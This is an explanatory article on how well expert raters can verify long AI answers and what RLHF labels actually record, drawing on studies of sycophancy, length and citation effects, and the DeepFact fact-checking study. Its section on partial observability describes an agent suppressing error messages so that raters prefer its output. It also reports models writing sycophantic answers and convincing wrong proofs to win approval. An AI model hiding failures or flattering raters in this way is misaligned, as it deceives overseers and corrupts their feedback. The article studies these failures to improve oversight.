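# When expert raters cannot verify AI answers in their own specialty

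## How expert judgments are used to train and test AI models

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models write. Some of these judgments become training data, which pushes a model towards the kind of answer people approve of. Others become test scores that developers use to measure how good a model is. Almost any careful reader can judge answers to everyday requests, but a question about drug interactions or algebraic topology calls for an expert rater, someone paid to judge AI outputs in a field they have trained in.

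Training and testing AI models with expert judgments depends on experts being able to tell right answers from wrong ones in the time they are given. Often they can. But language models now write long research reports, proofs and treatment plans, and checking one properly can take longer than the expert has. The expert must still submit a judgment, which may then reflect how convincing the answer was more than whether it was right.

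### From one judgment to a trained model

Suppose a cardiologist is comparing pairs of answers from a model in training. One question is about changing a patient's blood thinner, and she has fifteen minutes to choose between answers A and B. She reads both, looks up one of the trials they cite, and picks A. On some interfaces, she also rates how strongly she prefers it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rating scales that range from five points, with a tie in the middle, to eight points with no tie allowed. Developers often discard this rating before training and keep only the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The record doesn't show which claims she checked or whether she ran out of time.

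Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that turns such choices into a change in the model. A single choice is of little use alone, so the developer collects a great many and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. It is usually a language model itself, with a small added component that produces one number for a question and an answer together. The standard way to fit those numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

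$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model gives a probability of about 0.73 that the rater will prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference counts. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the cardiologist picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training adjusts the scores only slightly. If she picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment is nearly three times as large, raising B's score and lowering A's.

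Over many comparisons of similar pairs, the gap between their scores settles where the predicted probability matches how often people made each choice. If raters pick A 73 times in 100, the gap is about 1, whatever their reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator uses. A reward model trained on cardiologists' choices can therefore learn to score sound pharmacology or the impression that a specialist wrote the answer, depending on which one guided their choices.

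In the last stage, the model answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No cardiologist reads these answers, so a cardiologist's judgment affects them only through the score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs. People labelled pairs only in the first stage, which gathered about one million, and even there language models did much of the labelling, guided by similar examples that people had already judged. The second stage used no new human labels, so a habit that the human raters shared could have spread to the pairs labelled without them.

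Testing takes fewer steps than training. The developer again shows raters pairs of answers, one from the new model and one from a rival model, and counts how often they prefer the new model's answer.

### What raters record

The cardiologist's choice is a preference label, a record of which of two answers a rater prefers. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, since both may be wrong and one merely less so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that people make these judgments under time pressure and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

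A correctness label records whether a rater judges an answer or claim to be true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected such labels at Google DeepMind for *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters saw a single sentence from a response by Google's Gemini model, researched it online, and gave it a verdict such as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They used single sentences because trustworthy labels for whole responses were harder to collect. This is sensible for an experiment, but it removes much of what makes a long answer hard to judge, such as whether the sentences together support the conclusion.

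Either kind of label can come with written scoring criteria, often called a rubric, which range from a general scale to instructions for a particular question. On one five-point scale in Lambert, the top mark is for an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". A rater can judge clarity by reading the answer, but checking correctness may take hours of research, and the scale combines both in one number. Liu and colleagues instead tied their criteria to the task. Annotators had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts, and for code they had to have a language model run the program and verify the result. They could consult AI assistants but remained responsible for the final judgment.

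A reference answer is the one researchers treat as true when they score raters or models. If a program can compare a model's output with the reference answer, training can proceed without human approval. Developers do this for mathematics problems with known results, and they do something similar for code by running unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. But people still have to supply the reference answers, which can be wrong or based on a bad question. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets of correct and flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors. Of its 319 items based on medical exam questions, annotators marked 222 (about 70%) as reliable, meaning that they had confirmed the question and its options to be unambiguous. The researchers had picked these questions adversarially, so the share would probably be higher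 for ordinary exam questions.

### Why developers hire specialists

When the first language models went through RLHF, people were the only source of reliable feedback. Within a year or two, according to Lambert, models could write most training answers and judge many of them at far lower cost. People remained essential for establishing what is true and for work at the limit of what models can do, where a general reader often cannot judge an answer.

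In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, general crowdworkers were less accurate at checking facts than an AI rater with a search engine. The experiment recruited 475 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Their individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. People were still more accurate on the sentences where the AI was least confident, so they are still useful, but a developer who wants better ratings than the AI's own has reason to look for people who know more.

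It is harder to establish what those people earn and how long they get for each item. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and describes it mainly from the buyer's side. Developers usually go through data companies that recruit and manage the raters. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Buyers have to book work in mathematical reasoning and coding weeks ahead. The price of a dataset does not reveal a specialist's hourly rate, but these terms do suggest why checking time is scarce. With a fixed budget and weekly deliveries, an extra hour on one item leaves less time for the others.

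Jain and colleagues report that their non-expert participants averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, or a little under two and a half minutes per sentence. They report no pace for experts and do not suggest that this one was a limit. At that speed, rating an answer of fifty sentences would take about two hours, and these participants misjudged about one sentence in four.

### When checking is as hard as producing

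These methods depend on the assumption that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions for why preference data works. This is plainly true in some cases. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 takes one multiplication. A diner can tell a good soup from a bad one without being able to cook. Comparing two answers is easier still, because a rater who finds a fatal error in one can prefer the other without establishing that it is right.

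In the factoring example, the answer is easy to check because multiplying the factors proves it. Many expert answers have no such short proof, so the checker has to redo much of the work. Recchia and colleagues write that verifying AI solutions is often difficult even for domain experts, and that accurate labels for the errors in long reasoning are slow and expensive to produce.

A long literature synthesis is hard for an expert rater to verify. Suppose a model summarises what sixty papers have found about a treatment. The rater can check whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it, which takes five hours at five minutes a paper. But this check won't show that the synthesis left out the one large trial with a negative result. To notice that, the rater must already know of the trial or repeat the literature search that the model was asked to do.

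Long proofs are hard to check for a different reason. A proof fails if any step fails, so a mathematician who has confirmed thirty pages of a forty-page argument cannot yet vouch for the theorem. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, and the mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Most proofs in ordinary mathematical prose cannot be checked this way.

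When a physician rates clinical advice from an AI model, the best evidence, the patient's outcome, is not yet available. Whether it was right to stop a drug may become clear in three months, or never. The physician can compare the advice with guidelines and experience, which catches many errors. But guidelines don't cover the complicated patients for whom someone might want a second opinion. Even a good outcome proves little, since patients also recover after bad advice.

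A rater can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues complain that most research on AI oversight measures whether judges correctly accept or reject a solution, with much less attention to whether they found the actual flaw. Their programming dataset includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but misdescribe the fault. A reader who trusted such an argument would get full marks on that item but might be misled on the next one. Researchers have begun to measure how often specialists judge long answers correctly, using AI research reports.

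### How capable the models are, and what scalable oversight means

The gap between producing and checking matters more as models take on longer work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original tests, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology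 Review. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution.

Models have done less well on work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its own specialists read and scored the designs and considered none of them useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Developers therefore rely most on expert judgment for the tasks on which models are hardest to assess, and they can track progress on those tasks only as accurately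 as the experts can judge the work.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest simply getting through more items. Most proposals use AI to help with the checking. One model may write a critique that points the rater to possible errors, or two models may argue opposite sides before a human judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model must justify its solution in a form that a weaker but trusted checker can follow. To test these methods, researchers need cases where somebody knows the right answer but the supervisor does not, and sandwiching experiments are designed around such cases.

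## What a label records when the rater cannot finish checking

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how useful the cardiologist's labels are if her fifteen minutes often run out before she finishes checking.

### A model of the unfinished check

Suppose that one answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong. With probability $v$ the rater completes the check, and then she picks the right answer. Otherwise she picks the more persuasive one, where persuasiveness means whatever features make a rater accept an answer whether or not it is correct. In a share $q$ of pairs, the wrong answer is the more persuasive. The probability that her label is correct is then

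$$P(\text{label correct}) = v + (1-v)(1-q)$$

The first term covers the pairs she finishes checking. The second covers the pairs she doesn't finish, but in which the right answer happens to look better.

When $q$ is 0.6, the wrong answer looks better in six pairs out of ten. A rater who finishes 80% of her checks then labels 88% of pairs correctly (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88). If the questions get harder and she finishes only 10%, she labels 46% correctly. With this $q$, her labels are worse than chance once $v$, the share of checks she finishes, is below 1/6.

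If right answers usually look better than wrong ones, so that $q$ is below 0.5, the labels are more accurate than a coin flip however little the rater checks. This is probably the normal case when people write the answers, because someone who knows a subject tends to write about it more convincingly than someone who doesn't. Language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested models on competition mathematics and found that when a model fails to solve a problem, it often produces an elegant-looking but incorrect proof. If a grader judged those proofs by their elegance, $q$ would be high on the problems that are hardest for the models.

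The model leaves out many complications. A real expert can finish a check and still be wrong, or find a fatal error in three minutes and stop. Both answers may be wrong, or each may be right about something different. But none of these complications helps the developer tell a finished check from an unfinished one.

### Why agreement between raters does not show accuracy

Asking several raters about each pair and taking the majority view works well when their errors are random and independent. If raters finish one check in ten and toss a coin whenever they run out of time, each is right 55% of the time. A majority of five such raters is right 59% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84%, because their errors fall on different pairs and mostly cancel out.

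Raters who fall back on persuasiveness make their errors on the same pairs. In the 40% of pairs where the right answer looks better, all five raters pick it. In the other 60%, the majority is right only if at least three of the five complete the check, which happens less than 1% of the time when $v$ is 0.1. Overall, the majority is right about 40.5% of the time, compared with 46% for a single rater. Adding more raters brings the majority's accuracy closer to 40%, because the few who finish checking are more likely to be outvoted.

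With $q$ still at 0.6, and assuming that raters finish or fail to finish independently of one another, the model gives these figures:

| Share of checks finished ($v$) | One rater is right | Majority of five is right | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 40.5% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 96.5% | 81% |

Voting helps only when raters finish more than half of their checks. Agreement between raters is an unreliable test of quality. As the last column shows, raters who check almost nothing agree more often than raters who check most things, because they all respond to the same surface features of the answer.

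Developers and researchers do treat agreement this way. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where researchers submit scientific questions and vote between two AI-written answers that cite the literature. When a second expert from a similar field judged the same pair, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. When experts judged a pair again after at least two weeks, they repeated their choice 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the votes are of high quality, and they may be. But the simple model gives 82% agreement both when raters finish 82% of their checks and are right 89% of the time, and when they finish 18% and are right 51% of the time. Asking the same person twice doesn't show which is happening, because an answer that looked better two weeks ago will probably still look better.

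*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of lawyers' judgments, also warns that raters can agree closely because they all rely on the same surface cues, which are only loosely related to quality. Low agreement is still a useful warning that something is wrong with the labels, but high agreement should be treated as a sign of accuracy only when other evidence, such as known answers, supports it.

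### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can miss something important because they ran out of time, or because the model did part of its work out of sight, for example on a website or in a program the rater never opened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical treatment of raters who see only part of what happened.

In this theory, an AI agent passes through a sequence of states $s$, which has a true value $G(s)$ to the person the agent works for. The rater doesn't see $s$. She sees observations, forms a belief about what probably produced them, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief, with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen $s$, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ instead of $G(s)$. $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is the value she would expect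 after seeing only the observations that $s$ produces.

The paper's simplest example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skipped installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user still has to discover it. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a log with no mention of the package hides a failure, she gives that log an expected value of −1.2. She prefers it to the log with the visible error, so the agent that hid its failure wins the comparison. She would have to be more than 83% sure that something was hidden to prefer the log with the visible error. Her reasoning is sound, but she underestimates the chance that the agent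 hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. Write $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ for the average overestimation error of a policy $\pi$, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average value as it appears to the rater. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if

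$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In words, the rater overestimates it by more, and it also looks better to her. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent corrects the rater's underestimate of its work but does worse overall as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's. Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by RLHF's learned standard but not truly best. If the same state always produces the same observation, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that RLHF would not rank top.

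The theorem concerns what training rewards when data are unlimited, so it doesn't predict how often a real model behaves this way. It also depends on the rater not knowing the agent too well. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy exactly would make no systematic error, even without seeing anything. Similarly, in the simple model, a rater who knew that $q$ was 0.6 could pick the less persuasive answer whenever she ran out of time and be right in 60% of those pairs. In practice she can't know $q$, because nobody tells her which of her unfinished judgments were wrong.

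If the developer knows what the rater could see and what she believes, the training method can account for both. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed, and the adjusted method recovered the best policy in three. In the fourth, the labels did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no one can infer from her choices how much she would mind the suppression.

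### Confident answers and agreeable answers

Most of the controlled experiments on what raters fall back on when they cannot finish checking an answer have used crowdworkers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded by giving language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do everyday things, and people recruited through Prolific marked errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

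| Version of the answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Hosking and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers received £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair, including checks for several other kinds of error. The researchers' figures are also rough. They called themselves "experts" in quotation marks, and their 300 answers covered five versions, or about 60 each, so every percentage in the right-hand column reflects only a handful of errors. The gap between the columns is still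 too wide for sampling to explain.

General impressions also affected judgments of fact. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers paired with the wrong question. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. The workers agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

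These labels were for correctness, and factual accuracy counted even less in overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues worked out how much each type of error lowered the score that other crowdworkers gave an answer. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise quality scores, but people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive.

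Agreeing with the user can also win a rater's approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studied sycophancy, where a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by confirming a user's mistaken belief. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic, using 23 features such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

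Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. In one, a user thinks the sun looks yellow from space, and the sycophantic answer agrees, claiming that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white. To make the sycophantic answers as convincing as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each sycophantic answer with a correct one that explained the user's mistake. The crowdworkers had no internet access, so they were in the position of a rater who cannot check.

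Crowdworkers usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The false explanations were good enough to persuade some of them. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and neither can confirmation bias unless they happened to share those beliefs. Sharma and colleagues suggest collecting more opinions per pair as one remedy. Under the simple model, that would make labels more accurate for misconceptions that most raters recognise and less accurate for the rest.

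The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had similar trouble, choosing the sycophantic answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually chose it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Because the model was trained on both human and AI judgments, these figures don't measure how often people err. The bare correction was as true as the explained one, so the difference shows how much presentation matters.

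### Length, formatting and citations

For longer answers with sources, the largest sets of votes come from websites where people compare two anonymous models. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from the public on answers by models that can search the web. The initial SciArena votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Both teams used the Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers. A positive coefficient means answers with more of that feature tended to win.

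| Feature | Miroyan and colleagues (public) | Zhao and colleagues (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Citations that do not support it | 0.27 (irrelevant ones) | −0.154 (irrelevant or contradicting ones) |

If two answers are otherwise equal, a coefficient of 0.334 means that a one-unit lead in scaled length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 58%. With a coefficient of 0.141, the same lead raises it to about 54%.

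In the last row, members of the public rewarded an irrelevant citation almost as much as one that supported the claim, so they seem to have responded mainly to the presence of a citation. The researchers penalised citations that did not fit. This is some of the best evidence that specialists check things that other people don't. But a researcher can often tell from the title alone that a citation is off topic, while noticing that an answer has left out an important trial takes far more work. The votes don't show how often the researchers noticed such omissions.

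*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) observed ten domain experts assessing answers with full citations. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others found wrong citations by accident or not at all. The sample is small, but if this is typical, $v$ can be low even when the information needed for a check is on the screen. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tried to make expert judgments less superficial by having five experts evaluate reports on their own questions, because the person who asked a question knows what a full answer has to include.

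The effects of length and citations also depend on what else an analysis controls for. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for how varied the sources were and how much each answer said that the other did not. Length then had no reliable effect, and each standard deviation of extra citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers who voted preferred answers with more distinct content and more varied sources. Some of the apparent preference for length was therefore probably a preference for content, which is a good reason to prefer an answer.

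Hou and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training and found that longer answers had an advantage of 21.4 points. These annotators also marked answers down by 10.1 points when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. That is sensible, but it is another thing a reader can check without opening any of the papers. All of these figures are correlations, and the two sets of experts had different instructions and compared different models.

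*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite result for citation counts. When evaluators voted on literature reviews, the number of citations had an almost decisive effect, even where the review discussed each reference only briefly. There is no obvious way to reconcile this with the SciArena results. A long list of citations may impress people until they have a reason to look at the cited work.

Evidence on formatting is weaker. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs and chose the version with markdown (such as headings and bullet points) 57% of the time. The margin of error was about 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Most of the study's AI judges preferred markdown far more strongly. Zhao and colleagues avoided the issue on SciArena by asking models for plain text and using another model to make the formatting consistent.

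Only one of these studies both used practising professionals and deliberately changed a surface feature. Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years in practice, to compare pieces of legal work written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had told the model to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and analytical depth. The lawyers picked the piece meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. They had up to twenty minutes for each judgment but took a median of 1.9 minutes.

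The better piece was usually also the longer one. To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker pieces to be longer than the better ones and brought lawyers back to judge 300 matched pairs. If being longer helps a good piece as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or around 11 of 17 percentage points, was associated with length. Without it, they would have picked the better piece about 56% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not call all of this bias. Good legal work often covers edge cases and competing interpretations, which takes space, so a lawyer who favours the longer document may be using a reasonable shortcut.

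### How much correctness the labels still carry

Most of the data don't support the conclusion that expert labels measure persuasiveness rather than correctness. In the 15,000 comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, truthful answers were more likely to win, other things being equal. Their crowdworkers generally preferred true answers to false ones even without the internet. The researchers on SciArena favoured citations that supported the claim. In a small study in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators chose the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of the 57 comparisons where they expressed a preference, although an AI judge assigned the scores.

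Features that persuade raters can also be signs of accuracy. In their experiment, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in technical, expert-sounding language and in 25.0% of those written in simple words. A rater would have been right to trust the technical answers more, at least in that small sample, but wrong to favour the assertive ones. So $q$ depends on which features a rater responds to and on which models wrote the answers.

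The evidence about specialists is much thinner than the evidence about crowdworkers. The experiments on assertiveness and sycophancy come closest to testing whether raters prefer a wrong answer because it sounds right, but their participants had no special training in the subject. The studies of researchers and PhD annotators have no reference answers, so they can show what these experts preferred but not how often they were right. The lawyers' study had a known better answer, but it was better because it was more precise and thorough, and the study did not test whether lawyers would catch a convincing legal error planted in an answer. Specialists may well resist persuasion better than crowdworkers because they know more before they start to check, but they also get the questions on which that knowledge is least likely to be enough.

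Even a reliable figure for specialists' accuracy would not show how often they finish checking. Suppose their labels are right 70% of the time. In the simple model, they could be finishing half of their checks while wrong answers look better in 60% of pairs, or finishing none while wrong answers look better in only 30%. In the second case, the labels are right only when the right answer also looks better, and training a model to win such comparisons could make that happen less often.

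## How accurately specialists check AI research reports in their own field

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately specialists check deep research reports, long syntheses that an AI agent writes after searching the web and reading the sources it finds. The experts checked reports that answered their own questions, in fields where they had published. Among the ordinary claims, the researchers hid some whose truth was already known. Without AI help, the experts judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

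This is the most direct test so far of whether experts can verify long AI answers in their own specialty, but the figure is easy to misread because most of the hidden items were false.

### The experts and the reports

Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they would be checking. The researchers chose students over professors because senior researchers in the pilot often knew the fine details less well, despite their broader knowledge. Pilot raters also had trouble outside their specialty, even in a closely related area. For example, someone who worked on training language models with reinforcement learning was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report about retrieval (giving a model documents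 to answer from).

Each expert wrote six research questions that published literature could answer, on topics they knew well. Three AI systems, including OpenAI's and Google's deep research products, wrote two reports each. From these six reports, the expert kept the three they felt most confident they could verify, one from each system. These experts had an easier task than most raters, who judge answers to other people's questions and rarely get to skip the hard ones.

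A report can contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled 40 from each. They favoured claims that were central to the report's argument and claims that an AI fact-checker had flagged as doubtful. Each claim was one sentence, and the expert had to judge it against the whole literature, not only the source it cited. If any detail lacked support, the entire sentence counted as unsupported.

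The experts had good reason to be careful. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew they had to pass tests hidden among the claims to receive full pay.

### How the researchers made claims with known answers

About a quarter of the claims were known-answer items. Most of these were real sentences from the reports that the researchers had made false. One sentence credited a 2025 paper with a finding about how antibiotic resistance spreads in soil, and a 2012 paper with a different finding. The researchers swapped the two papers. In another, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third described a study of 245 Duolingo learners in which persistence was among several factors linked to better listening scores. The altered version said that persistence was the primary factor and that motivation and age had little influence.

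The researchers didn't need to be specialists to use this method, because they only had to confirm that their change had introduced an error. That takes far less work than checking an unaltered claim against the literature. For the true items, they picked sentences that made a narrow factual claim, such as a single statistic, and explicitly cited a source. A language model checked that the cited source supported each sentence, and then a person checked again.

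The final test set had 621 claims from 15 reports. It included 143 known-answer items, of which 120 were planted errors and only 23 were true.

### What the 60.8% measures

The experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, an accuracy of 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims (84%) were unsupported, this figure mostly measures how many errors the experts missed. Someone who marked every claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%, but would be useless as a fact-checker, since about 73% of the claims in the test set that were not planted errors were supported.

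The totals also imply that the experts accepted between 28% and 47% of the 120 planted errors. If they got all 23 true items right, all 56 of their mistakes were planted errors they accepted, or 47%. If they got every true item wrong, they still accepted 33 planted errors, or 28%. The real figure is probably closer to 47%, because the true items were narrow claims supported by their citations and should have been the easiest to judge.

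The same experts could score much higher if true and false claims appeared in their natural proportions. If they accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones, they would be right about 87% of the time on the rest of the test set, where 27% of claims were unsupported. They would still approve nearly half of the false claims.

The 53% catch rate could mean that the experts finished 53% of their checks and accepted whatever they had no time to verify. The data can't confirm this, since an expert might also open the right paper and misread it. Huang and colleagues describe the experts' stated confidence as high, so most of them probably didn't think their checks were unfinished.

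### Auditing an AI's evidence

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure called audit-then-score, which treats the experts' labels as a first draft. It works as follows:

1. The experts label every claim, and these labels become the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the benchmark's, it has to supply evidence and a written explanation.
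3. The expert compares the agent's case with the existing one and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels, and a new agent can then challenge those.

The experts did this three times, with a stronger agent each time. The researchers didn't tell them how good the agents were, but did tell them that both the agents' verdicts and their own could be wrong. Huang and colleagues make clear in the published abstract that the "four rounds" in some descriptions of the study include the unaided one.

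| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit (SmolAgents with GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit (DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% or 86.0% |
| Third audit (DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The paper's two figures for the second audit differ by one item. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checking agent, searches widely for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks detailed questions of each document, because a summary may leave out the detail needed to judge whether a claim is true.

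The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling, partly because there were fewer claims to check and partly because the work went faster. Based on the time shares in the table, experts spent a little over half as long per claim in the first audit as in the unaided round, and about 30% as long in the later audits, when they had already seen many of the claims.

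Skipping some of the disputes would have saved more time and lowered accuracy only slightly. Huang and colleagues replayed the audits, resolving only a random share of the disputes in each round. Accuracy still reached 89.5% when they resolved three quarters of the disputes, but fell to 76.2% when they resolved one quarter.

### What happened in the first audit

The researchers also grouped the known-answer items by whether the expert, the agent and the final label were right. The totals match the first audit, and the percentages convert exactly into item counts.

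| Expert alone | Agent | After the audit | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 2.8% |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 11.2% |

Adding up the rows shows that the experts were right on 87 items (61%) on their own, the agent on 104 (73%), and the audited labels, which combine the two, on 115 (80%). The combination can be more accurate than either only when the experts and the agent make different mistakes and somebody can tell which of them is wrong.

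The experts were fairly good at telling whether they or the agent was right. They changed their minds on 32 of the 40 items where the agent was right and they were wrong, and kept their answers on 19 of the 23 where they were right and the agent was wrong. If they had resolved all of these disagreements correctly, they would have got 127 items right, or 89%.

The experts corrected none of the 16 items that both they and the agent had got wrong, because an audit begins only when the two disagree. In the finished benchmark, these shared mistakes look the same as well-established facts. Only an agent that doesn't make the same mistakes can uncover them, which may be why accuracy kept rising as the agents improved.

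### Better judgment or better evidence

The improvement could mean that people judge better as auditors, or that the agents found evidence the experts had missed. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the study for general readers, attributes it to the change of task. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

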